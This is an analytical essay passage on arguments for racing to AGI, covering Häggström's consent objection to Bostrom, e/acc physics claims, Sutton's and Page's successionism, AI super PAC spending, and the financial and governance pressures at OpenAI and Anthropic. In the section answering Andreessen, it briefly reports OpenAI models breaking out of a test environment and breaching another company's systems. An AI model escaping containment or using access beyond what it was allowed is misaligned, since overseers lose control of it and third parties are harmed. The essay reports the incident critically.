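In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom and Amodei, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that AI companies are risking everybody's life without asking, whereas a heart patient agrees to surgery and risks only one life. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing the whole family in the back. Even that driver asks the passengers first. Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and calls the omission elitist.

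Häggström concedes that the medical rule can't apply unchanged, because no large technology could go ahead if every person on Earth had a veto. He asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, after elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

A defender of speed could reply that delay also harms people who never agreed to it. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from an early launch and more to gain, so a healthy majority that voted to wait would deprive them of their best chance. He thinks a policy that gives extra weight to the worst-off should favour an earlier date. But that justifies giving those people a strong voice in the decision, not leaving it to a handful of companies whose leaders mostly belong to none of these groups.

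### Can a large enough promise excuse any risk?

In Bostrom's simple model, the acceptable risk approaches 100% as the promised lifespan grows. Häggström thinks few people reason this way. He expects most people would find it absurd to ask what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 would be worth a chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom grants that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. When he adjusts the model for this caution, the best delays get longer, but the overall pattern remains.

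Very large numbers are also a problem for people who argue for caution. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and counting 10 quadrillion future people raises the figure to 10 billion. By that reasoning, almost any tiny risk could rule out almost any project. Häggström compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. He prefers to argue from the danger to people now alive.

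Some people name the highest risk they would accept. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson chose 2%, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. But labs release many models, and if each carried a separate 2% risk of extinction, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. The limit would therefore have to cover the whole path to AGI, including every competitor's models.

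### How quickly the benefits would arrive

Even if an AI system invented a drug in a week, patients might still wait ten years for it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than AI's capabilities will. They agree with sceptics that clinical trials are a bottleneck in medicine, since regulation and risks to patients make trials take years.

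Hospitals have also learned to be careful with AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

Amodei anticipated the point about trials, arguing that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Drugs with large effects get through faster, and regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. Approved medicines also tend to reach patients, unlike many other inventions that work. His reply is persuasive for a drug that cures an infection in a week. It is weaker for the anti-ageing drugs that produce the very long lifespans in Bostrom's model, because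 they take decades to show their full effect unless scientists find a reliable early measure of it.

Slow adoption weakens the case for haste only to the extent that it would hold back new medicines until a fixed date, regardless of when AGI arrived. Suppose AGI arrives in 2029 and its medicines then need ten years of testing. A year's delay in AGI would move the medicines from 2039 to 2040, and would lead to as many deaths as if they were adopted immediately. But if hospitals and regulators won't be ready for the medicines until 2039 in any case, AGI could arrive in 2030, or even later, without causing any additional deaths.

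Kapoor and colleagues conclude from the bottleneck that people should work on faster and more efficient drug testing, including testing in computer simulations. That would save lives sooner without adding to the risk of extinction. Better medicine from existing AI would also reduce the harm of delaying AGI. Bostrom says that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, even without AGI, it might make sense to postpone AGI for 50 years. He thinks a quick fall in deaths before AGI is unlikely, because new treatments need long trials and time to spread. Medicines developed by AGI would face the same obstacles, but in his model death rates drop as soon as superintelligence is launched.

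### What the utopian case implies for safety investment

Utopists have a strong reason to fund safety research, because AGI's cures would help no one if it killed everyone. Delay is harder for them to accept, because people would die waiting for the cures. In Bostrom's formula, a developer whose system starts out too dangerous should launch once the risk has fallen to a set level. A safety breakthrough makes that launch earlier but no safer. In Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), actors who care mainly about their own survival should accept larger gambles than would be rational for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger.

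The case against delay applies more clearly to the whole world than to any single lab. Bostrom notes that any leader's advantage is only a few months. If one lab paused for six weeks and a rival launched in the meantime, the cures would arrive on time and almost no one would die because of the pause. The pause would also add little safety, because the rival's system would carry its own risks. Someone who makes the utopian case needs a further reason to want to beat that rival, such as a belief that the rival would be a worse builder.

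Safety research can delay AGI even without a formal pause. In Li Gan's scenario, a lab that halves capability research's share of compute loses 4.1 months. About 21 million people die worldwide in that time. Even if AGI would have saved all of them, the extra safety research would be worth the delay for people now alive if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about a quarter of a percentage point. Anyone who puts that risk at 10% or more, and thinks research can reduce it at all, should readily accept the delay.

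## The accelerationist case, and those who would welcome AI successors

Unlike utopists, who can accept a delay if it improves safety enough, accelerationists doubt that delay improves safety at all. They expect competition and everyday use to make AI safe without it. The best-known accelerationists belong to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement whose name plays on effective altruism.

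### From audio chats to a manifesto

Four pseudonymous Twitter users described e/acc in a newsletter in May 2022. One of them, "Beff Jezos", was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), an audio chat transcript from diyhpl.us, Verdon recalls that the founders met in such chats and bonded by mocking effective altruists, AI safety advocates and everyone else who wanted to control other people's lives.

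Marc Andreessen brought these ideas to a much larger audience. He co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies and published his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023. Four months later, he published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which includes a list of "patron saints" that begins with Beff Jezos.

The list also includes Nick Land, a British philosopher whose older accelerationism is much bleaker. In *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land describes something like "a brake failure", in which events move too fast for institutions to decide anything. He sees capitalism as a process that remakes society regardless of what people want. Andreessen borrows Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" but insists that the machine "works for us". Xenogothic, a blogger from the older movement, criticizes e/acc as "a centrist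 accelerationism" in *Effective Accelerationism* (2023).

### The argument from physics

Verdon set out the movement's theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, posted under the name Beff in July 2022. He starts from work by the physicist Jeremy England on how matter can rearrange itself to absorb more energy from its surroundings. Verdon infers that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy (roughly, disorder). He argues that life is good at this and that intelligence makes it better. He sees companies and states as larger organisms that compete for resources, and capitalism as a way of moving resources to the ones that use them best. He concludes that people should speed the process up and follow the "will of the universe".

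The word "exponentially" comes from a real result in physics, the Crooks fluctuation theorem. In simplified form, it is

P(process) / P(reverse process) = e^σ,

where σ is the entropy that the process produces, in suitable units. A dropped egg breaks far more often than a broken egg reassembles itself, because breaking produces a lot of entropy. But the theorem compares a process only with its own reverse. It doesn't rank two different futures, so it can't show that the one that uses the most energy is the most likely. A fire can release a forest's stored energy in a few days, and there are still plenty of forests.

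Even if a prediction about the universe is correct, it doesn't follow that people should want the predicted outcome. Philosophers call inferring that something is good because it is natural the naturalistic fallacy. A reader who commented on Beff's notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a cancer because the patient's body will return useful nutrients to the soil. According to a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum thread *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, members of the movement answer that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. That reply weakens their own call to action, since nobody needs to hurry along an outcome that is certain. If people can change the outcome, they still have to decide whether it is good.

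### Has progress paid off?

Most of Andreessen's case rests on history and economics rather than physics. In the a16z essay, he writes that human intelligence has raised living standards about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years, and that AI will extend the improvement. He adds that people also panicked about electric light, cars and radio. The manifesto cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its economic value, with the rest going to everyone else.

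Andreessen's best example of the harm caution can do is nuclear power. He calls the campaign against it perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. He has a point, because air pollution from coal has killed far more people than nuclear accidents have. He also writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder".

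Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, a post on an economics blog, agrees that technology usually improves life for most people, but not always, and says that good policies matter a great deal. Vaccines, for example, which Andreessen lists among technology's successes, reach the public only after trials that regulators require. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) objects that he ignores or belittles evidence of harm.

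Past success is also weak evidence about very rare disasters. Suppose historians listed 300 major inventions, none of which wiped out humanity. If each had carried a separate 1% risk of doing so, humanity would have had about a 5% chance of surviving them all. A perfect record therefore makes a risk much above 1% unlikely, but it can't rule out a 1% risk, and that is enough to outweigh the lives lost in a year's delay.

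Andreessen answers that AI can't have motives of its own. In the a16z essay, he calls the idea that it might decide to kill people "a profound category error", since AI is not alive and people own and control it. He adds that it won't come alive "any more than your toaster will". But a system needn't be alive to do damage that its makers didn't intend. The OpenAI models that broke out of a test environment in 2026 and breached another company's systems were also code that people owned. That incident doesn't show that AI will kill anyone, but it does show that people can own a system without controlling it.

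### Markets as fault-finders

Accelerationists also argue that nobody can plan safety in advance. Andreessen cites the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that no central planner can collect the knowledge needed to run an economy because it is scattered among buyers and sellers. Beff's notes add that regulators use crude models of a chaotic system and that errors at the top of a hierarchy spread downwards. On this view, it is better to release products, see what breaks and fix it.

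Experience supports part of this argument, since users do find faults that designers overlook. The sepsis tool that looked accurate in its maker's tests missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, and more internal testing might not have revealed the problem.

Developers can learn well from how their products are used when failures are visible, limited and reversible, and when the customers who suffer them can go elsewhere. A coding assistant that deletes files meets most of these conditions, but a model that helps someone release a deadly virus meets none of them. Most of the virus's victims never bought anything, so they can't punish the seller by leaving. A commenter on the LessWrong thread *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* says the main disagreement is whether markets by themselves push AI towards what people want.

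Verdon supports his faith in competition with a theorem from biology. R. A. Fisher showed that the average fitness of a population rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness. In its simplest form,

dw̄/dt = Var(w),

where w is each member's growth rate and w̄ is the average, weighted by size. Beff's notes conclude that a society should encourage variety and avoid rules that reduce it.

The formula is correct if each member's growth rate stays fixed, but "fitness" in it means only growth. If a careful lab that grows by 10% a year and a careless one that grows by 30% start at the same size, average growth is 20% and the variance is 0.01. The average rises by about one percentage point in the first year, but only because the careless lab now makes up more of the industry. Whether competition improves safety depends on whether safer labs grow faster, and the theorem has no bearing on that.

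### Restraint and concentrated power

Andreessen's political argument has fewer gaps. He borrows the terms "Baptists" and "bootleggers" from Prohibition in the United States, when Baptists sincerely wanted to ban alcohol and bootleggers profited from the ban. In his a16z essay, he warns that sincere people will demand rules for AI and large companies will shape them to keep out competitors. He says this happened after the 2008 financial crisis, when Congress passed a law to restrain the largest banks and they grew even larger. Silicon Republic's *A16z’s Marc Andreessen speaks out against AI doomer cults* reports his alternative, which is to let AI companies build "as fast and aggressively as they can" but not let the big ones form a government-protected cartel.

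People with very different politics, such as Schneier and Sanders, share this worry. A $20 million safety test is a minor expense for Google but may bankrupt a company with 30 employees.

But racing concentrates power too, because few organisations can afford enough chips to compete at the frontier, with or without regulation. This dependence on chips also weakens Andreessen's claim that, because AI is only "math and code", restraint would require a world government watching every computer. Anyone can copy a published model, but training a frontier model takes an enormous data centre that is hard to hide. A rule that applied only to the few developers with such data centres would exempt most start-ups, though it would still give government more power over the largest companies. The concern about concentrated power is therefore a good reason to write narrow rules and to watch who helps draft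 them, but a weaker reason to have no rules.

The arguments about progress, markets and power could all hold even if Verdon's physics is wrong, because each depends on history or economics. But the claim that growth in intelligence is the universe's purpose would fail, and with it much of the reason to be indifferent about whether the intelligence is human.

### No separate budget for safety

Andreessen says techno-optimists "are not Utopians", because they take people as they are and improve things step by step. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, disputes this. In the manifesto, Andreessen does look forward to almost free energy, prices near zero and humans settling other planets, a future that is hard to tell apart from the one utopians want.

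The two groups differ more clearly over safety, which utopists think needs its own resources. Accelerationists think companies make products safe by competing for customers and fixing their complaints, so they see a separate safety team or a planned pause as mostly waste. Andreessen's manifesto lists "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the names of a 60-year "demoralization campaign" against technology.

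In Bostrom's timing formula, the best delay is zero if the chance of catastrophe starts at 1%, even when safety work could cut that risk by 90% a year. It is also zero at almost any starting risk if waiting doesn't reduce the risk. Accelerationists tend to believe both that the risk is tiny and that waiting wouldn't reduce it, and either belief is enough to rule out a delay.

Andreessen does take seriously the danger that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments will use AI. He proposes prosecuting crimes under existing law and using AI for defence, for example in cybersecurity and biology. Using AI for defence is sensible, but it may require the kind of delay he opposes. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, defenders need it before attackers get it, so someone has to delay the general release while defenders fix the flaws. OpenAI did something similar with Astra's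 strongest hacking abilities.

### People who would welcome AI successors

Andreessen wants machines to serve people and hopes the human population will grow to 50 billion or more. Verdon is less attached to humans, and his position is close to successionism. In his notes as Beff Jezos, he declares "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and predicts that intelligence must leave biology behind to spread through space.

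Successionism is a view about who should inherit the future, so a successionist could still want a slow and careful handover, and an accelerationist could want AI to remain a tool forever. Contributors to *What is up with e/acc*, another LessWrong thread, disagree about how much the two groups overlap. One says that most of the movement simply likes new technology and regards a ban on AI as no better than a ban on penicillin. Another replies that many members openly see AI as humanity's successor.

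The computer scientist Richard Sutton is the most prominent person to defend succession in public. He won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. In a 2023 talk he urged people to prepare for succession and not to resist it. He gave his reasons in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or other body speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how the world should be run.
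2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession, either to AI or to humans enhanced by it, is inevitable. The first step in his argument is weaker than it looks, because countries without a common government have still agreed to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. His conclusion is also only a forecast. As a reason to welcome succession, he adds that people can choose to see AIs as their offspring and take pride in them.

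Google's Larry Page reportedly holds a similar view, but the accounts come from other people. The physicist Max Tegmark has described an argument at a party in which Page told Elon Musk that digital life is the natural next step in cosmic evolution and that people should let digital minds go free. By Tegmark's account, Page called Musk a "speciesist" for siding with humans. Musk has told much the same story and says the quarrel was one of his reasons for helping to found OpenAI, which became another competitor in the race.

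The best argument for succession is that a mind's worth shouldn't depend on what it is made of. If a machine could love, suffer and understand as deeply as a person, valuing it less because it runs on silicon would be prejudice. Parents accept that their children will replace them, and many hope their children will be wiser.

But equal worth doesn't justify replacement. If machine minds mattered as much as human ones, that would be a reason to treat them well and make room for both. Parents also don't expect their children to push them aside, and most of the eight billion people now alive have not agreed to hand the world over to machines.

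The successor might also have no experiences at all, which would be a problem by the successionists' own standard. Beff's notes dismiss this worry, arguing that "zombie" intelligences would lose out in evolution to conscious ones. But competition rewards what a system does, and nobody has shown that a system must feel anything to do it well. In the LessWrong thread about Beff Jezos, a defender of Verdon points out that Verdon values consciousness and so would regard a world with less of it as worse. That is a fair answer to people who accuse him of wanting everyone dead. But valuing consciousness also gives him a strong reason to go slowly and find out whether an AI is conscious before letting it take over.

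### Money and allies in Washington

Few voters have heard of e/acc, but some of its backers are rich and well connected. In *Effective obfuscation*, a post on her newsletter Citation Needed, Molly White calls the philosophy a thin veneer on the industry's usual impulses. Political donations can't show whether she is right, because a donor who believed the manifesto and one who only wanted higher profits would both oppose regulation.

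Leading the Future, the largest AI political network, began in August 2025 with about $100 million. It consists of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

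AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, though a good part of that came from groups that favour safeguards. Their biggest fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state law that imposes safety duties on large AI developers, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts their combined spending on the race slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or two fifths of everything the two networks spent on primaries. Bores lost, but Stan notes that the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety.

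Accelerationists had more direct influence in the White House. In 2025 the venture capitalist David Sacks became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, became a senior adviser on AI policy. Sacks later accused Anthropic of frightening people to win favourable regulation, a charge close to the one Andreessen had made about bootleggers.

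Their main goal in Washington was preemption, which means using federal power to override state laws. It has been hard to achieve:

- In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill.
- In November 2025, Republicans in Congress tried again, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.
- In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.
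- In June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill with a three-year override. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

The movement was already losing public support when Amodei and other lab leaders called for a slower pace in September 2026. Sledge found that by late October the AI networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, and that Leading the Future had mostly backed candidates in safe seats. Sam Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. In November, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Graham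 lost, and on the same night voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, 2026), so some of the candidates the industry backed would probably have lost anyway. Being angry about data centres is also different from wanting to slow down AGI. Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election, and the fight over state AI laws went on. The privacy group EPIC had, as of the end of November, contested every federal attempt to preempt them since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

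## The commercial case: profit, investors and those who follow the boom

A person can want AGI soon for the money, without hoping for utopia or believing that progress is good by default. The company that sells the most capable AI could earn a great deal, and so could its shareholders, its lenders and the firms that rent it chips.

The best argument for the profit motive is that safety research is expensive and sales can pay for it. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. In private notes from November 2017, which OpenAI published in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Greg Brockman estimated that the nonprofit would need no more than $150 million for 2018 and recorded Elon Musk's warning that fundraising was "super hard". Today, 1% of Anthropic's quarterly revenue is $170 million. Safety researchers also need frontier models to study, and few donors could pay to train one.

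Customers impose some discipline on AI companies, as accelerationists argue, because they can take their business elsewhere. A stock market listing adds more, because a listed company has to publish its accounts and can be sued for misleading investors. Anthropic's application to list its shares, for example, revealed how much it owes for computing. Optimists quoted in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) also expect the threat of civil or criminal liability to make companies careful.

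These are good reasons to think that a profitable lab can afford safety work. But the same revenue also pays for capability research, and a lab that depends on growing sales has to keep releasing models that people want to buy.

### The revenue and the bills

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Revenue grew by 47% over the previous quarter, down from 144% the quarter before. Costs rose faster than sales, so an operating profit of $974 million became an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic mainly blamed computing capacity bought under short-term contracts. It also recorded a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity, and would have made an operating profit without it. Its net loss was $23.3 billion,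 most of which was an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares.

Anthropic's spending commitments to suppliers are much larger than its losses. It has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, or about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. About $70 billion of that is due within 12 months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in other computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

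Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had together committed more than $3 trillion by late October, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). That figure includes energy, leases of up to 30 years and some spending unrelated to AI. It also overlaps with the labs' own commitments, because these companies build data centres that the labs have promised to rent.

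Mills cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over the next five years. She argues that frontier labs will have to earn a profit on this investment, so they must outpace their competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both preparing to list their shares, also need to keep producing better models to justify their valuations.

### How fixed commitments make delay costly

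Suppose a lab earns $17 billion a quarter and owes $17.5 billion a quarter ($70 billion a year) for chips and data centres. It plans to release a new model at the start of January and expects quarterly revenue to grow another 47%, to about $25 billion. Its safety team then asks for three more months of testing.

| January to March | Release in January | Release in April, fixed payments | Release in April, some payments cancelled |
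|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $25 billion | $17 billion | $17 billion |
| Chips and data centres | $17.5 billion | $17.5 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Left for salaries and everything else | $7.5 billion | −$0.5 billion | $4.5 billion |

The cost of the delay is the revenue the lab loses minus the expenses it avoids. In the last column, the lab had rented $5 billion worth of chips by the month to serve the new model's customers. It loses $8 billion in revenue but can cancel the rentals, so the delay costs $3 billion. If the payments were fixed, the same delay would cost $8 billion.

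The loss may continue after April. If the lab's growth resumes three months late, its revenue will be behind the original plan in every later quarter. Some customers may also have signed long contracts with a rival in the meantime.

Fixed commitments put the most pressure on labs that are short of money. An $8 billion loss wouldn't ruin Anthropic, because it would use up only about 5% of the $146.6 billion the company had in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. A lab with little cash would have to raise money just after missing its sales forecast, when investors would probably demand tougher terms.

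Fixed commitments to pay for chips make delays expensive, but a lab could reduce the loss by renting its spare chips to someone else. That should be easy while chips are scarce, though the most likely customers include its rivals. Because the lab has to pay for the chips anyway, it could also use them at little extra cost, either to run safety tests on the postponed model or to train the next one.

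Labs have a good financial reason to choose multi-year compute deals. Nolan reports that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under Anthropic's multi-year deals, and that the company plans to replace it with long-term capacity. Short-term contracts would make it less expensive for a lab to slow down, but investors who reward higher profit margins encourage it to give up that flexibility, often years before anyone knows how dangerous the models trained on that compute will be.

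### Labs, technology giants and opportunists

Frontier labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to fund them, so they need outside capital and fast-growing sales. Price competition adds to the pressure. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would have been about $600 million higher without contractual discounts and price cuts on new models.

Large technology companies have other sources of profit, so they could in principle wait longer. They race partly to protect those profits, since a good enough AI assistant could replace a search engine or much of an office software suite. They also make money when other companies race, by selling them computing services. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business. If OpenAI slowed down, Microsoft could lose sales and part of the value of its stake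 in OpenAI, then about 27%.

That dependence has become a risk for Microsoft. An analysis of its filings suggested that OpenAI accounts for around 70% of its AI revenue (Corden, 2026, *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*). Microsoft has responded by developing its own models, which adds another competitor to the race (Sweezy, 2026, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*). The following month, Microsoft gave up its exclusive access to OpenAI's models, according to Malik (2026, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*).

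Opportunists, who are in the race for money or status, may be investors, founders or employees. They are hard to identify because they have an incentive to repeat what believers in AGI say. A falling market offers a rough test, since people who were following the crowd tend to leave, while believers may see a chance to buy cheaply.

Such a fall came in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq Composite share index dropped 5.5% on 5 November, and the PHLX index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributed the 5 November drop to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' election victory would slow the building of data centres. The sellers weren't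 necessarily opportunists, since someone could firmly expect AGI and still doubt that chip makers' shareholders will profit from it.

Such a fall may not slow the race. New data centres become harder to finance, which should eventually slow the growth of compute. But a lab still has to pay for the data centres it has already signed contracts for, and it can rely less on selling shares to raise the money. It then has more reason to release its next model early and to cut work that brings in no revenue that year, including some safety research.

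### The $100 billion definition of AGI

The most quoted evidence that the race is about money is an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, cites a December 2024 report that the two companies had defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. The institute sees this definition as plainly commercial reasoning.

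Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's technology, but those rights excluded AGI, so the contract needed a test for when AGI had arrived. A profit figure is easier to verify than a claim about intelligence. Microsoft also had an interest in a high threshold, which would extend its rights. The clause is good evidence that Microsoft wanted a return on its investment, but much weaker evidence of why OpenAI's researchers wanted to build AGI.

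### Musk v. OpenAI

A lawsuit provided better evidence about the founders. Musk, who gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, sued the company, Altman and Brockman in 2024 for betraying its charitable mission. He wanted the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure and direct $150 billion in damages to charity.

Brockman's private notes were the most damaging documents. In September 2017, while the founders were negotiating with Musk over a for-profit company, he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Two months later, according to *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026), he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions". He also worried that a promise to Musk to stay a nonprofit would be "a lie" if they changed course three months later. At the trial, Musk's lawyer pressed Brockman to admit that building a $30 billion fortune was far outside OpenAI's mission, Local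 News Matters reported.

OpenAI replied that Musk's lawyers had picked out fragments. It published longer extracts, in which Brockman wrote that converting the company without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". According to OpenAI, Musk had agreed to a for-profit structure in 2017 but demanded majority ownership and full control, and said he wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars. The talks failed, and he left in February 2018.

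On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, without deciding whose account was right. The judge then dismissed the claims (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The nine jurors were unanimous and took less than two hours (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk said he would appeal.

Private notes are more revealing than a company's website, because the writer doesn't expect the public to read them. But people also write down passing thoughts, and opposing lawyers choose which ones to quote. Brockman's notes are convincing evidence that he wanted to be rich. They don't show that he wanted this more than he wanted AGI to go well, or that he started working on AGI for money.

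They also can't show that OpenAI would have remained a nonprofit if its founders had been indifferent to wealth. OpenAI (2024) says it had concluded from its research by early 2017 that AGI would require billions of dollars' worth of compute. A founder who cared only about the mission and believed OpenAI had to build AGI itself would have faced the same shortage of donors, and might well have created the same kind of company.

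### Nonprofit control and capped returns at OpenAI

OpenAI's founders knew that investors' interests could conflict with the mission, so when the company created a commercial arm in 2019, it kept the nonprofit's board in control and capped investors' returns. Under the old rules, profits above 100 times an investor's original stake would have gone to the nonprofit, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

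The cap would have spread the wealth from AGI more widely, but it did little to discourage haste, because investors could gain from speed until their returns reached the limit. An investor whose $10 million had grown to $200 million, for example, still gained from every further sale.

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but it couldn't run the company without its employees.

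In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to take control away from the nonprofit altogether. Investors had made part of their promised funding conditional on a new structure, Fortune (2025) reported. The newsletter Obsolete obtained a letter in which OpenAI's lawyers defended a revised plan, and concluded in *What OpenAI told California's attorney general* that the company feared anything that would slow its fundraising. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, objected to the original proposal and negotiated a compromise, which took effect on 28 October 2025. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by critics of the plan, compares the three arrangements:

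| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 proposal | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit control | Over management | None | Over safety and security; appoints the company's directors |
| AGI reserved for the nonprofit to govern | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | About 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares |

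OpenAI's recapitalization removed the cap on investors' returns, but it includes a strong rule on safety. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), directors of the commercial company must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in safety and security matters. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board.

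How those powers are used depends on the people who hold them. When the new structure began, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who didn't also sit on the company's board, although the agreement requires at least two such directors within a year. Directors who serve on both boards must disregard shareholders' interests when they consider safety. Shareholders can also remove up to a third of the company's directors in any 12-month period by a two-thirds vote.

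Not For Private Gain also objects to the nonprofit's right to extra shares, which takes effect if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The group fears this will make the nonprofit favour speed. The price would have to grow about 17% a year, and a three-month delay would use up less than 2% of the time allowed, so the right to extra shares should have little effect on the timing of any single release. The nonprofit's existing stake may matter more. It was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, so a delay that cut OpenAI's value by 10% would have cost the nonprofit $13 billion.

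OpenAI's safeguards have only partly held. Removing the profit cap made the company more attractive to investors, and no outside authority insisted on keeping it. Nonprofit control survived in a narrower form because two public officials had the power to object.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's directors, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, 2026) describes the trust and a second safeguard, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The seven co-founders hold this share through a company they own. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote.

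Public shareholders would therefore have almost no power to make Anthropic move faster or be more careful. The founders lose their special vote once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended. State officials have less say over such changes than they had at OpenAI, because Anthropic was never a charity.

The trust remained in place during preparations for a stock market listing, when investors have most reason to demand ordinary voting rights. It has not yet been tested by a public conflict like the one at OpenAI in 2023. The trust also does not remove the pressure of contracts, because even a board that cared only about safety would have to find $70 billion to meet Anthropic's commitments over the next 12 months.

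### Is talk of AGI a sales pitch?

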